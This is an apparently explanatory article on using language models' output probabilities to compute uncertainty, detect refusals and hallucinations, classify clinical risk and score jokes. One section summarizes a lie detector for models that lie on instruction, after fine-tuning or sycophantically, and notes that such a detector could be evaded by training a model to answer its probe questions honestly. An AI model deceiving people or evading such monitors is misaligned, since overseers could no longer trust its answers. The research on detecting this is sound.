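# Reading Meaning from a Language Model's Output Probabilities: Detection, Semantic Entropy and Controlled Generation

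## What a model's output probabilities are and what they leave out

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To write, it draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Users normally see only the pieces it drew. The probabilities also show how likely each of the other pieces was at every step.

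Researchers use a model's output probabilities to detect properties of a text, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request, and to measure how uncertain the model is about an answer, so that people know when to check it. They also steer what the model writes by changing the probabilities before it samples from them. All of these uses face the difficulty that the probabilities describe text, while users mostly care about what the text means and whether it is true.

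### From logits to a next-token distribution

The pieces are called tokens, and they are words or fragments of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put a typical token at three or four characters, though very common sequences usually get a token of their own. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. At each step it computes a score for every one of them, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. With *z* for a logit and *T* for a setting called temperature, the probability of token *i* is

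$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The full set of these values is the next-token distribution.

Suppose a toy model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and has only three possible first tokens: "Paris", "It's" and "London", with logits 1.61, 1.39 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these logits are about 5, 4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences and a temperature above 1 flattens them.

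| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 | Surprisal at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| It's | 1.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| London | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 2.30 |

Changing the temperature never changes the ranking, but it moves the chance of "London" from 2% to 19%, even though the temperature carries no information about France. Probabilities from two runs are comparable only if the temperature was the same.

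Training also affects the probabilities, so two versions of one model can give the same string very different probabilities. Developers first train a model to predict text from the web, books and other collections, which produces a base model. Further training on example conversations, or with rewards for good answers, produces a post-trained model. Given the question about France, a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", as a quiz sheet would, while a post-trained model answers the question.

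Model interfaces usually report the logarithm of a probability, the log-probability, because the probabilities of long texts become too small to handle comfortably. Its negative is the surprisal of the token that came:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log p(\text{token})$$

"Paris" has a surprisal of 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and "London" one of 2.30. Token entropy is the average surprisal over the whole distribution, with each token weighted by its probability:

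$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the toy model at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.94. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three were equally likely. Entropy describes the distribution before the draw, so if the model draws "London", the surprisal of that outcome is 2.30 but the entropy is still 0.94.

### Judging a score against the truth

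Output probabilities are useful when they correlate with something people care about, most often error. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by its supposed source, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Hallucinations have quite different causes. Farquhar and colleagues single out confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions are identical. A popular misconception that the model repeats every time is a different kind of failure, and uncertainty is a poor indicator of it.

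Calibration and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) are two common ways to check a score against the truth. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose an error detector scores two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the detector's AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

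Scores can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but it ruins the calibration. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) preferred AUROC for free-form answers because checking calibration would have required the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, and nobody can list them all.

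### Whole answers and the effect of length

Most answers run to more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. For an answer *s* with tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a prompt *x*,

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x) \qquad \log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

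If the toy model always follows "It's" with "Paris", the answer "It's Paris" has probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Each token's probability is at most 1, so adding a token can't raise the product. Suppose a second prompt asks for a full sentence, and the model writes a correct one of twelve tokens, each with probability 0.8. The sentence's probability is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 0.07, which is lower than the 0.1 that the toy model gave to the wrong answer "London". A detector that flagged low-probability answers would therefore flag the correct sentence first.

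The usual remedy is length normalization, which replaces the sum of the log-probabilities with their mean. Converted back from logarithms, as in the formula that *LUMOS* (2026) uses to score answers, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

The twelve-token sentence now scores 0.8 and "London" still scores 0.1. (Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is 1 divided by this quantity.)

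The fix assumes, as Kuhn and colleagues read it, that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. Farquhar and colleagues use it but concede that it has little theoretical justification, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes it as an ad hoc solution. The assumption is sometimes roughly right, but it is doubtful for trivia questions, where the expected answer is a word or two and a long reply may itself be a bad sign.

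Length normalization also treats every token as equally informative, which *LBR* (2026) objects to in work on recommender systems. If a twelve-token sentence has eleven routine tokens with probability 0.99 each and a city name with probability 0.3, its normalized score is 0.90. Almost all the uncertainty is about the city name, which decides whether the sentence is true, but averaging hides that uncertainty. TokenSAR instead takes a weighted average, giving a token more weight the more its removal changes the meaning of the question and answer.

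After length normalization, the scores are no longer probabilities. In the toy example, "Paris" keeps its 0.5, but "It's Paris" has two tokens, so its score rises from 0.4 to 0.63, the square root of 0.4. It now outranks "Paris", and the three scores sum to 1.23. The model does not sample answers at these rates, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out, so any result that depends on sampling probabilities no longer applies.

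Experiments on length normalization have given mixed results. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answer multiple-choice questions by scoring each option. Length normalization raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy school science questions. In the 2026 work on multimodal models, normalization had only small, inconsistent effects on short answers to questions about images, but the normalized score proposed there did best of the methods compared on long answers.

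*UMAS* (2026), which estimates uncertainty in systems built from several language models, reports the opposite result. Rebuilding its detector on per-token log-probabilities lowered the AUROC from 0.745. In the same tests, answer length alone predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 among answers of similar length. When length carries evidence about error, dividing by it discards that evidence. I don't expect a general rule, so dividing by length has to be tested on each task.

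### One meaning, many strings

Even a perfect correction for length would leave a deeper problem, because the model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens rather than to meanings. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the same three probabilities as the toy model, assigned to the complete answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". The entropy over the strings is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10, which suggests that the model is very uncertain about the answer. But the first two strings make the same claim. Adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, with an entropy of 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. Semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings, builds on this step.

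Splitting a meaning across strings can also change which answer ranks highest. Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface form competition. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, even though the model's information about population was the same.

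*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the effect. It sums, over the listed options, the total probability of all an option's synonyms minus the probability of the option as written. If "Paris" and "London" are the listed options in the toy example, the result is 0.4, the probability that went to "It's Paris". The paper also shows that if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, reassigning it cannot change the winner. In the toy example both quantities are 0.4, so London would only tie with Paris even if it received all the probability on unlisted strings.

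Holtzman and colleagues corrected for how common a phrase is by dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a bare lead-in such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on the easy school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. How common a phrase is can apparently help identify the right answer in some cases, and the division removes that useful information along with the bias against rare phrases.

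A single string can also have several meanings. "She left the bank at noon" may be about a river or about money, but the model gives the string one probability, not one for each reading. Short answers depend even more on context. As Farquhar and colleagues note, "Paris" on its own asserts nothing; it becomes a claim about the capital of France only when paired with the question. Any method that compares the meanings of answers must therefore take the prompt into account.

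Both problems stem from the text used to train models. Holtzman and colleagues observe that language models capture what people are likely to write, which differs from what is plausible or true. People seldom write down the obvious, and they often repeat popular mistakes.

### Three levels of access

A researcher's access to the model determines how much of this they can compute. If the model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters and run it, so the researcher can read and change every logit at every step. Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families.

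The next level is a commercial interface that returns some log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets a user request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and sometimes returns fewer. The user can compute the surprisal of the generated token but can only bound the token entropy, because the rest of the vocabulary is missing. The same interface lets the user add a bias to selected logits before sampling. In the toy example, adding 2.3 to the logit of "London" would raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.53. Some models offer less than the documentation suggests. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.4 often got a log-probability for the chosen token but an error when they asked for alternatives.

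At the lowest level of access, the user gets only text, and the leading commercial models have been moving toward this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which some smaller models in the family allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Google announced log-probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later found them missing from newer models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them. Anthropic's interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to its compatibility guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward also reject any temperature below 1.

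Someone who can see only a model's text can still estimate its probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the toy model is asked its question 100 times, "London" should come up about 10 times, give or take 3. Farquhar and colleagues used this method with GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities when they ran their experiments. They sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in each group as the estimate. The method needs many calls for each question, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not appear in the sample.

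## Detecting a property from a single next-token distribution

Where log-probabilities are available, running a model for a single step can be enough to detect a property of a text. This is faster than estimating a probability by asking the model the same question a hundred times. The researcher writes a prompt whose next token depends on the property, runs the model for one step and reads the next-token distribution. A formula then turns the distribution into a number, or a classifier uses the whole list of probabilities to assign a label. For example, a prompt for detecting jokes could contain a message, the question "Is this a joke?" and an instruction to reply "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" has 0.2, the detector labels the message a joke.

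### How much of the distribution is visible

The full distribution of an open model often covers more than 100,000 tokens, while commercial interfaces return a short list at most. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe now archived, the limit was five tokens per position. The limit is now 20, but a request for several candidates can still return only one. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues received only one when they requested five from GPT-5.4 for *From Tokens to Semantics* (September 2026). A later post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that a request for 20 had begun to work on GPT-5.4 but still returned an error on GPT-5.4 mini.

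Whether a model reports log-probabilities can also depend on its settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model reports them only when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default, and the original GPT-5 doesn't report them at all. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of log-probabilities when asked to answer in a fixed data format, although GPT-4.1 handled the same request. This is a problem for detection, because a fixed format is a good way to make the next token depend on the property.

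Access can also end without warning. The developer J_Kvt's classifier failed overnight when Google's newer Gemini models stopped returning log-probabilities, according to the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* listed October 16, 2026 as its retirement date. Anyone building a detector on a commercial model should first check the provider's current documentation and send a test request.

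A short list still holds most of the probability. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, which presents a hallucination detector, measured the share that the top candidates cover on 12 models:

| Candidates per token | Share of probability covered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% |

An interface that reports only the most likely tokens may omit one that a detector needs, but the reported probabilities still limit how likely that token can be. If the top 20 tokens cover 0.97 of the probability and "No" is not among them, then "No" has at most 0.03, and no more than the twentieth token has. The bounds are much wider if the interface reports only the top token, such as "Yes" with a probability of 0.6. The other 0.4 could all belong to "No" or to other words such as "Maybe", so the share of "Yes" in the combined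 probability of "Yes" and "No" could be anything from 0.6 to 1.

### Adding up the label words

The simplest detector adds up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each label. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* to study how four models judge a patient's risk of diabetes. They took 768 records from a public dataset of women aged 21 and over, which also shows who developed diabetes within five years. They turned each record into a short description, for example of a 50-year-old with six prior pregnancies, a glucose level of 148 and a body mass index of 33.6. They then prompted the model to classify the patient's risk in exactly one word, HIGH or LOW.

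Even a one-word reply can take several forms. "HIGH", "High" and "high" are different tokens, and each usually has another version with a space in front. The researchers listed the variants of each label in advance and summed their probabilities. With *V*<sub>H</sub> and *V*<sub>L</sub> for the two sets of variants and *x* for the prompt,

$$q_H = \sum_{v \in V_H} p(v \mid x) \qquad q_L = \sum_{v \in V_L} p(v \mid x)$$

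The decision is HIGH if *q*<sub>H</sub> is larger than *q*<sub>L</sub>, and LOW otherwise. For a continuous score, they divided by the total for both labels, which removes the probability of all unrelated tokens:

$$P(\text{HIGH} \mid \text{HIGH or LOW}) = \frac{q_H}{q_H + q_L}$$

Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "HIGH", 0.14 to "High", 0.44 to "LOW", 0.01 to "Low" and 0.01 to everything else. A detector that counted only the all-capitals forms would choose LOW, by 0.44 to 0.40. Including the variants makes *q*<sub>H</sub> 0.54 and *q*<sub>L</sub> 0.45, so the detector chooses HIGH, with a score of 0.54 / 0.99, or about 0.55. The same comparison can be written as log-odds, log *q*<sub>H</sub> − log *q*<sub>L</sub>, which is 0.18 here. Log-odds are zero when the labels are equally likely and positive when HIGH is more likely.

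In this study, the two sets of variants together held at least 0.999 of the probability on average for every model, and never less than 0.98 on any prompt. The scores therefore accurately record which label each model would write, but the labels were often wrong. When the prompt did not mention the consequences of different errors, the models assigned HIGH to 88–98% of the patients who went on to develop diabetes, but also to 51–72% of those who did not.

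Some of these false alarms come from the threshold of 0.5. At that score the labels are equally likely as next tokens, but it isn't necessarily a sensible threshold for calling a patient high-risk. A user with some labeled patients could look for a better one, though this wouldn't change how the score ranks patients. Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as standard statistical methods on the same data, so the models did contain usable information about risk.

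The score is also sensitive to sentences that should not affect it. When the researchers added a statement that a missed case and a false alarm were equally costly, every model moved toward LOW. The median change in log-odds ranged from −0.25 to −1.125 across models. A shift of −1.125 would lower a patient's score from 0.75 to 0.49, reversing the decision.

They then varied the stated costs. If a missed case goes from twice to 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the score for HIGH should rise. If a false alarm goes from twice to 20 times as costly as a missed case, the score should fall. They tested four models with three wordings of the cost statement, and the score moved in the right direction both times in only two of the 12 combinations. These were the larger models Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B with the original wording, and both failed with each of the two paraphrases. In most of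 the failures, a larger number in the prompt moved the score in the same direction regardless of which error it described. A label-word score therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as on the patient, so a detector needs to be tested with several phrasings.

### When the first token misleads

The clinical prompt tightly constrained the models' answers. With a looser prompt, such as "What is this patient's risk of diabetes?", the answer might begin with "Elevated", "Moderate" or "Based". These words compete with "HIGH" for probability, an effect Holtzman and colleagues described as surface form competition. A longer list of synonyms helps only partly, because an opening such as "Based" fits any answer.

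Dividing by the total for the labels can hide how little probability the model gives them. If *q*<sub>H</sub> is 0.60 and *q*<sub>L</sub> is 0.30, the score is 0.67. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, the score is also 0.67, although the model would begin its answer with some other word 97% of the time. Anyone who reports the score should therefore also report the total, *q*<sub>H</sub> + *q*<sub>L</sub>.

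When the total probability of the labels is low, the leading label may differ from the answer the model goes on to write. Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question and gives 0.90 to "The", 0.05 to "A", 0.03 to "C" and 0.01 each to "B" and "D". The label-word method picks A, but the model will most likely begin with "The" and may continue with "The answer is C". Some of the probability of "A" may also reflect its use as an article at the start of a sentence.

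In the 2024 paper *My Answer is C*, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues measured such mismatches in models trained to follow instructions by comparing the option with the highest first-token probability to the option in the written answer. At worst, the two disagreed in more than 60% of cases. Heavy training on conversations or on safety made the mismatch worse. Stricter prompts, including ones that told the model to start with the option letter, did not remove it. Before relying on first tokens, a researcher can let the model finish a few hundred answers and count how often the first-token option matches the written one.

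A researcher can test whether a model favors grammatical sentences by comparing the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or by asking the model which sentence is better and reading the label words. *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that the direct comparison generally gave better results, and that the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model may therefore score poorly on a label-word test because of the question, even if its other probabilities reflect the property well.

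### Giving the whole distribution to a classifier

A list of label words requires someone to guess in advance which tokens matter. To detect refusals, Arditi and colleagues (2024) summed the first-token probabilities of a prepared set of typical openings, such as the start of "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) instead gave a classifier the log-probabilities of all available first tokens. They wanted to detect boilerplate, meaning interchangeable responses such as refusals and replies to a thank-you. A provider that recognized boilerplate after one token could stop generating or pass the request to a cheaper model.

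They built a dataset of about 3,000 chats in four classes:

- **Refusal:** harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of such prompts. Some stood alone, and others came after a harmless exchange that a language model had invented.
- **Chat:** about 500 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary tasks, together with longer conversations that a language model had continued in the role of the user.
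- **Thanks:** 500 conversations whose last message the researchers replaced with one of 250 thank-you messages.
- **Hello:** about 30 greetings with no other request, which made up only about 1.4% of the data.

The classifier was *k*-nearest neighbors with *k* = 3. It finds the three training chats whose log-probability vectors are closest to the vector of a new chat, and takes a majority vote of their classes. For example, a model with only three possible first tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "You're", might have the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for two refusals in the training data, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for an ordinary chat. If these are the three nearest neighbors of a new chat with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the vote is two to one for a refusal. A real vector can have more than 100,000 entries, but the procedure is the same. Every model needs its own classifier, because the vectors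 of different models are not comparable.

Kainan and Zychlinski used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the chats into five parts and testing the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The table gives overall accuracy and the F1 score for two of the classes. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that the classifier finds, and its maximum is 1.

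| Model | Kind of model | Accuracy | F1, Refusal | F1, Hello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | small, open | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | small, open | 0.995 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | small, open | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | reasoning, open | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | reasoning, open | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | commercial, top 20 only | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.826 |
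| GPT-4o | commercial, top 20 only | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.941 |

The differences among the open models are too small to mean much. The class scores also don't quite match the accuracies. On Gemma, every class has an F1 of at least 0.997, which implies an accuracy of about 0.997, but the reported accuracy is 0.994. The drop on the two commercial models amounts to roughly 60 to 80 wrong chats out of 3,000. Their interfaces returned only 20 candidates, but they are also different models, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the shorter list. The greetings class has so few chats that a handful of errors could explain its low scores.

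The reasoning models normally write out their thinking before they answer, and the first token of that thinking is of little use here. The researchers therefore inserted an empty thinking section and read the distribution that came after it. The model might respond differently if it thought about the request first, but letting it finish thinking would require most of the computation this method avoids.

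### Recognizing the response or the prompt

The accuracy of 0.99 measures how well first-token probabilities identify the type of prompt, which often but not always determines the type of response. The labels came from the source of each prompt, and nobody checked them against what the model wrote. If a model complied with a harmful request, the chat still counted as a refusal, and a prediction of refusal was scored as correct.

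The type of prompt may be easy to identify because thank-you messages have recognizable wording and AdvBench requests look quite unlike Alpaca tasks. A classifier that read only the user's text might do as well, but the study did not test one. Repeated text in the dataset also makes the task easier. The researchers drew 500 thank-you endings from a pool of 250 messages, and many prompts appear both alone and at the start of a longer chat. The cross-validation balanced the classes but did not keep related chats together, so a test chat could share a prompt or thank-you message with a training chat.

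With log-probabilities, the classifier could also get information about the prompt from tokens that the model will almost never write. On a log scale, the difference between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005 is as large as the difference between one in a hundred million and one in ten billion. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, the many thousands of unlikely tokens can therefore outweigh the few plausible openings, and small shifts in their probabilities could reflect the prompt's topic or style. This can't fully explain the classifier's success, though, since it still worked well on GPT-4o and Gemini with only the top 20 tokens.

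Two observations in the study suggest that the probabilities carry information about the coming response. The first comes from how the researchers used Alpaca. Some of its tasks have two parts, an instruction and the material to work on, and the researchers kept only the instruction. The data therefore contained requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. These chats were labeled Chat, but in the small models many of their vectors lay close to those of the refusals. A model without the sentence has to say that it can't help, so these vectors fit the coming response better than they fit the label.

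The second is a small experiment in which Kainan and Zychlinski asked three small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, once normally and once with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that banned the assistant from providing it. The ban moved the first-token probabilities toward the refusals. The user's message was the same both times, so it can't explain the shift alone. However, the system prompt also added prohibitive wording to the input, which might explain it. A better control would ban the recipe for a different cake, which would keep the prohibitive wording but shouldn't change the answer.

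The most direct test would use prompts of a single type that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, with labels taken from the written responses. If the first-token probabilities separated the two outcomes, prompt type could not explain the separation. Without that test, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a single distribution separates very different kinds of chat almost perfectly and probably reflects some unexpected refusals.

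Results on face images suggest that such a classifier may not transfer well to new data. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to detect attempts to fool a face recognition system with a printed photo or a video replay. Their method lies between the two described so far. They prompted models that accept images to answer "yes" for a real face and "no" for an attack, took the logits of 15 variants of "yes" and 25 of "no", and trained a small neural network on those 40 numbers. They trained it on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on all four. Their error measure is the average of the error rates on real faces and on attacks, so random guessing gives 50%.

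With InternVL3-8B, the trained network had an error of 16.2% on the dataset it learned from, compared with 30.1% for an earlier method that reads token probabilities without training. On the other datasets, the network's error rose to 36.0%, worse than the 33.4% from simply asking the model to write down a score. In three of the four models tested, at least one untrained method beat the network on unfamiliar datasets. The network had apparently learned features of its training images, such as those of a particular camera or lighting, that did not carry over. The boilerplate study reports only results within one dataset, so accuracy on real conversations could be a good deal lower.

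### Asking unrelated questions after a suspected lie

A detector can also combine distributions from several questions, as Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues do in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). They define a lie as a false statement from a model that demonstrably has the right answer, for instance because it gives that answer under normal conditions. After a suspected lie, their detector asks the model a fixed series of yes/no questions unrelated to the disputed claim. For each question, it records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", or just a 1 or a 0 if the interface returns only text. A logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the model lied.

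The detector can work without information about whether the disputed claim is true, because it relies on lying models giving a different pattern of answers to the unrelated questions. It was trained on GPT-3.5 under instructions to lie about factual questions. It also worked on other models, including models fine-tuned to lie, and on sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken view. It also detected lies that arose in a simulated sales conversation.

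The detector may be responding to the instruction to lie, which is still in the conversation when the follow-up questions arrive, although its success with models fine-tuned to lie without an instruction counts against this. But both an instruction and fine-tuning affect everything the model writes, including its answers to the unrelated questions. A single lie in an otherwise honest conversation might affect those answers much less. A developer who knew the questions could also evade detection by training a model to answer them as an honest one would.

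## Following probabilities through a whole text

Many properties of a text don't show at any single position. A joke may depend on its last word, and one wrong date can make a 200-token answer false. To detect such properties, researchers record the surprisal and token entropy at every position and use the whole sequence, or a summary of it, as features. They can also use a text that the model didn't generate. In teacher forcing, they feed an existing text into the model and record the probability it assigns to the actual next token at each position.

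### Surprise in a punchline

Humor is a useful test because theory predicts what the probabilities should look like. According to the incongruity theory, which Kant and Schopenhauer both supported, people laugh when something violates their expectations. A set-up leaves several continuations open, and the punchline departs from the likeliest one. Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, turned each half of this account into a number. With *x* for the set-up, *y* for a punchline of *n* tokens and *V* for the vocabulary, their formulas are

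$$U(x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid x, y_{<i}) \log p(w \mid x, y_{<i})$$

$$S(x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The uncertainty *U* is the average token entropy over the punchline, and *S* is its average surprisal. Take the joke "Why did the banker quit? She lost interest." If a model gives "She" a probability of 0.5, "lost" 0.01 and "interest" 0.2, the surprisals are 0.69, 4.61 and 1.61, and *S* is 2.30.

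Xie and colleagues computed both numbers with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on texts from a public humor competition. They kept jokes of exactly two sentences and compared them with pairs of consecutive sentences from texts that weren't jokes. This gave them 3,052 examples, half of them jokes. They then trained a standard classifier on different sets of features:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
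| None (random guessing) | 49.6% |
| Surprisal | 55.7% |
| Uncertainty | 57.4% |
| Uncertainty and surprisal | 58.3% |
| Word embeddings | 82.3% |
| Word embeddings, alliteration and rhyme | 83.0% |
| Word embeddings, uncertainty and surprisal | 83.7% |

Jokes tended to have higher uncertainty and surprisal than the other texts, as the theory predicts, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, distinguished the groups far better. The classifier used only the average embedding of each sentence, which discards word order, so vocabulary must separate most of these jokes from the other texts. Adding the two probability features raised the number of correct classifications by about 40 out of 3,052. Counting alliterations and rhymes gave about half that gain.

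The probabilities contain a little information about jokes that the averaged embeddings lack, but they seem to miss most of what makes a joke work. The pun in the banker joke is on "interest", but surprisal peaks one word earlier, on "lost", after which "interest" is fairly predictable. The line is funny because "interest" also has a financial meaning that fits the set-up, and a single probability for the string can't show that. A punchline of random words would have even higher surprisal. The theory concerns how many continuations the set-up leaves open, which the uncertainty score measures only loosely. Only the first distribution in its average comes directly after the set-up, and the others come after part of the punchline. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger model might do better, but it would have the same problems.

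The pattern also varies with the kind of humor. In *Dark & Stormy*, Govindarajan and Biester (2025) studied 1,778 entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, a competition to write the worst possible opening sentence of a novel. They counted the tokens that fell outside a model's 1,000 most likely candidates and found an average of 5.1 per contest sentence, compared with 2.0 per joke in a mixed collection of ordinary jokes. But the contest sentences average 70.5 tokens and the jokes only 19, so such tokens are rarer in the contest sentences, at about 7% of tokens compared with 11%. In the ordinary jokes, these tokens were more common in the first half than near the punchline, perhaps because a model has little context at the start. Govindarajan and Biester warn that high surprisal doesn't show where the humor is.

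Predicting how funny a joke is may be harder than predicting whether a text is a joke. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) includes the two formulas in its evaluation of jokes by language models, and similar scores can guide a model in writing puns. Both uses assume that more incongruity makes a better joke. *Jokes Aside* (2026) tested a related assumption on jokes with double meanings, using four measures of incongruity based on distances between meanings instead of token probabilities. None of the measures correlated with people's humor ratings.

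### Reading an answer as a sequence

A punchline comes at the end of a joke, but an error can be anywhere in an answer. Averaging the probabilities over all the tokens can hide it. HALT, Shapiro and colleagues' hallucination detector, keeps the probabilities for every token and uses a small neural network to find patterns in them.

For each token, HALT takes 20 log-probabilities, one for the token in the text and 19 for the most likely alternatives. It then computes five more features. The last column of the table gives the values of these five features for the toy model's answer "Paris", assuming that the previous token had a probability of 0.99. The toy model has only three candidates here: "Paris" (0.5), "It's" (0.4) and "London" (0.1).

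| Feature | Definition | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Mean over all the candidates | −1.30 |
| Rank | Place of the chosen token among the candidates, counting from 0 | 0 |
| Candidate entropy | Entropy of the candidates, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 | 0.94 |
| Alternatives entropy | The same without the chosen token | 0.50 |
| Change in decision entropy | Entropy of the two-way split between the chosen token and all the others, minus its value one token earlier | 0.64 |

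The resulting 25 numbers per token go into a recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the sequence at every token. One part of the network runs forward through the answer and another runs backward, so the summary at each position reflects the text on both sides. This helps when an error only becomes clear from a later sentence. HALT then selects the 15% of positions with the largest summary vectors, averages those vectors and converts the result into a probability of hallucination. Averaging over every position instead lowered the F1 score by 1.8 points.

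Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses to tasks such as question answering and summarization. They tested it on these tasks and others, including mathematics and code, and counted both false claims and invalid reasoning as hallucinations. Their main measure is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct responses.

| Input to the detector | Overall F1 |
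|---|---|
| Statistics over the whole response, best classifier | 0.43 |
| Sequence with 1 log-probability per token | 0.59 |
| Sequence with 5 | 0.64 |
| Sequence with 10 | 0.66 |
| Sequence with 20 | 0.67 |
| Sequence with 20, without the five derived features | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement over summary statistics came from using a single log-probability per token. Adding more candidates helped less and less, and the second ten added only about 0.01.

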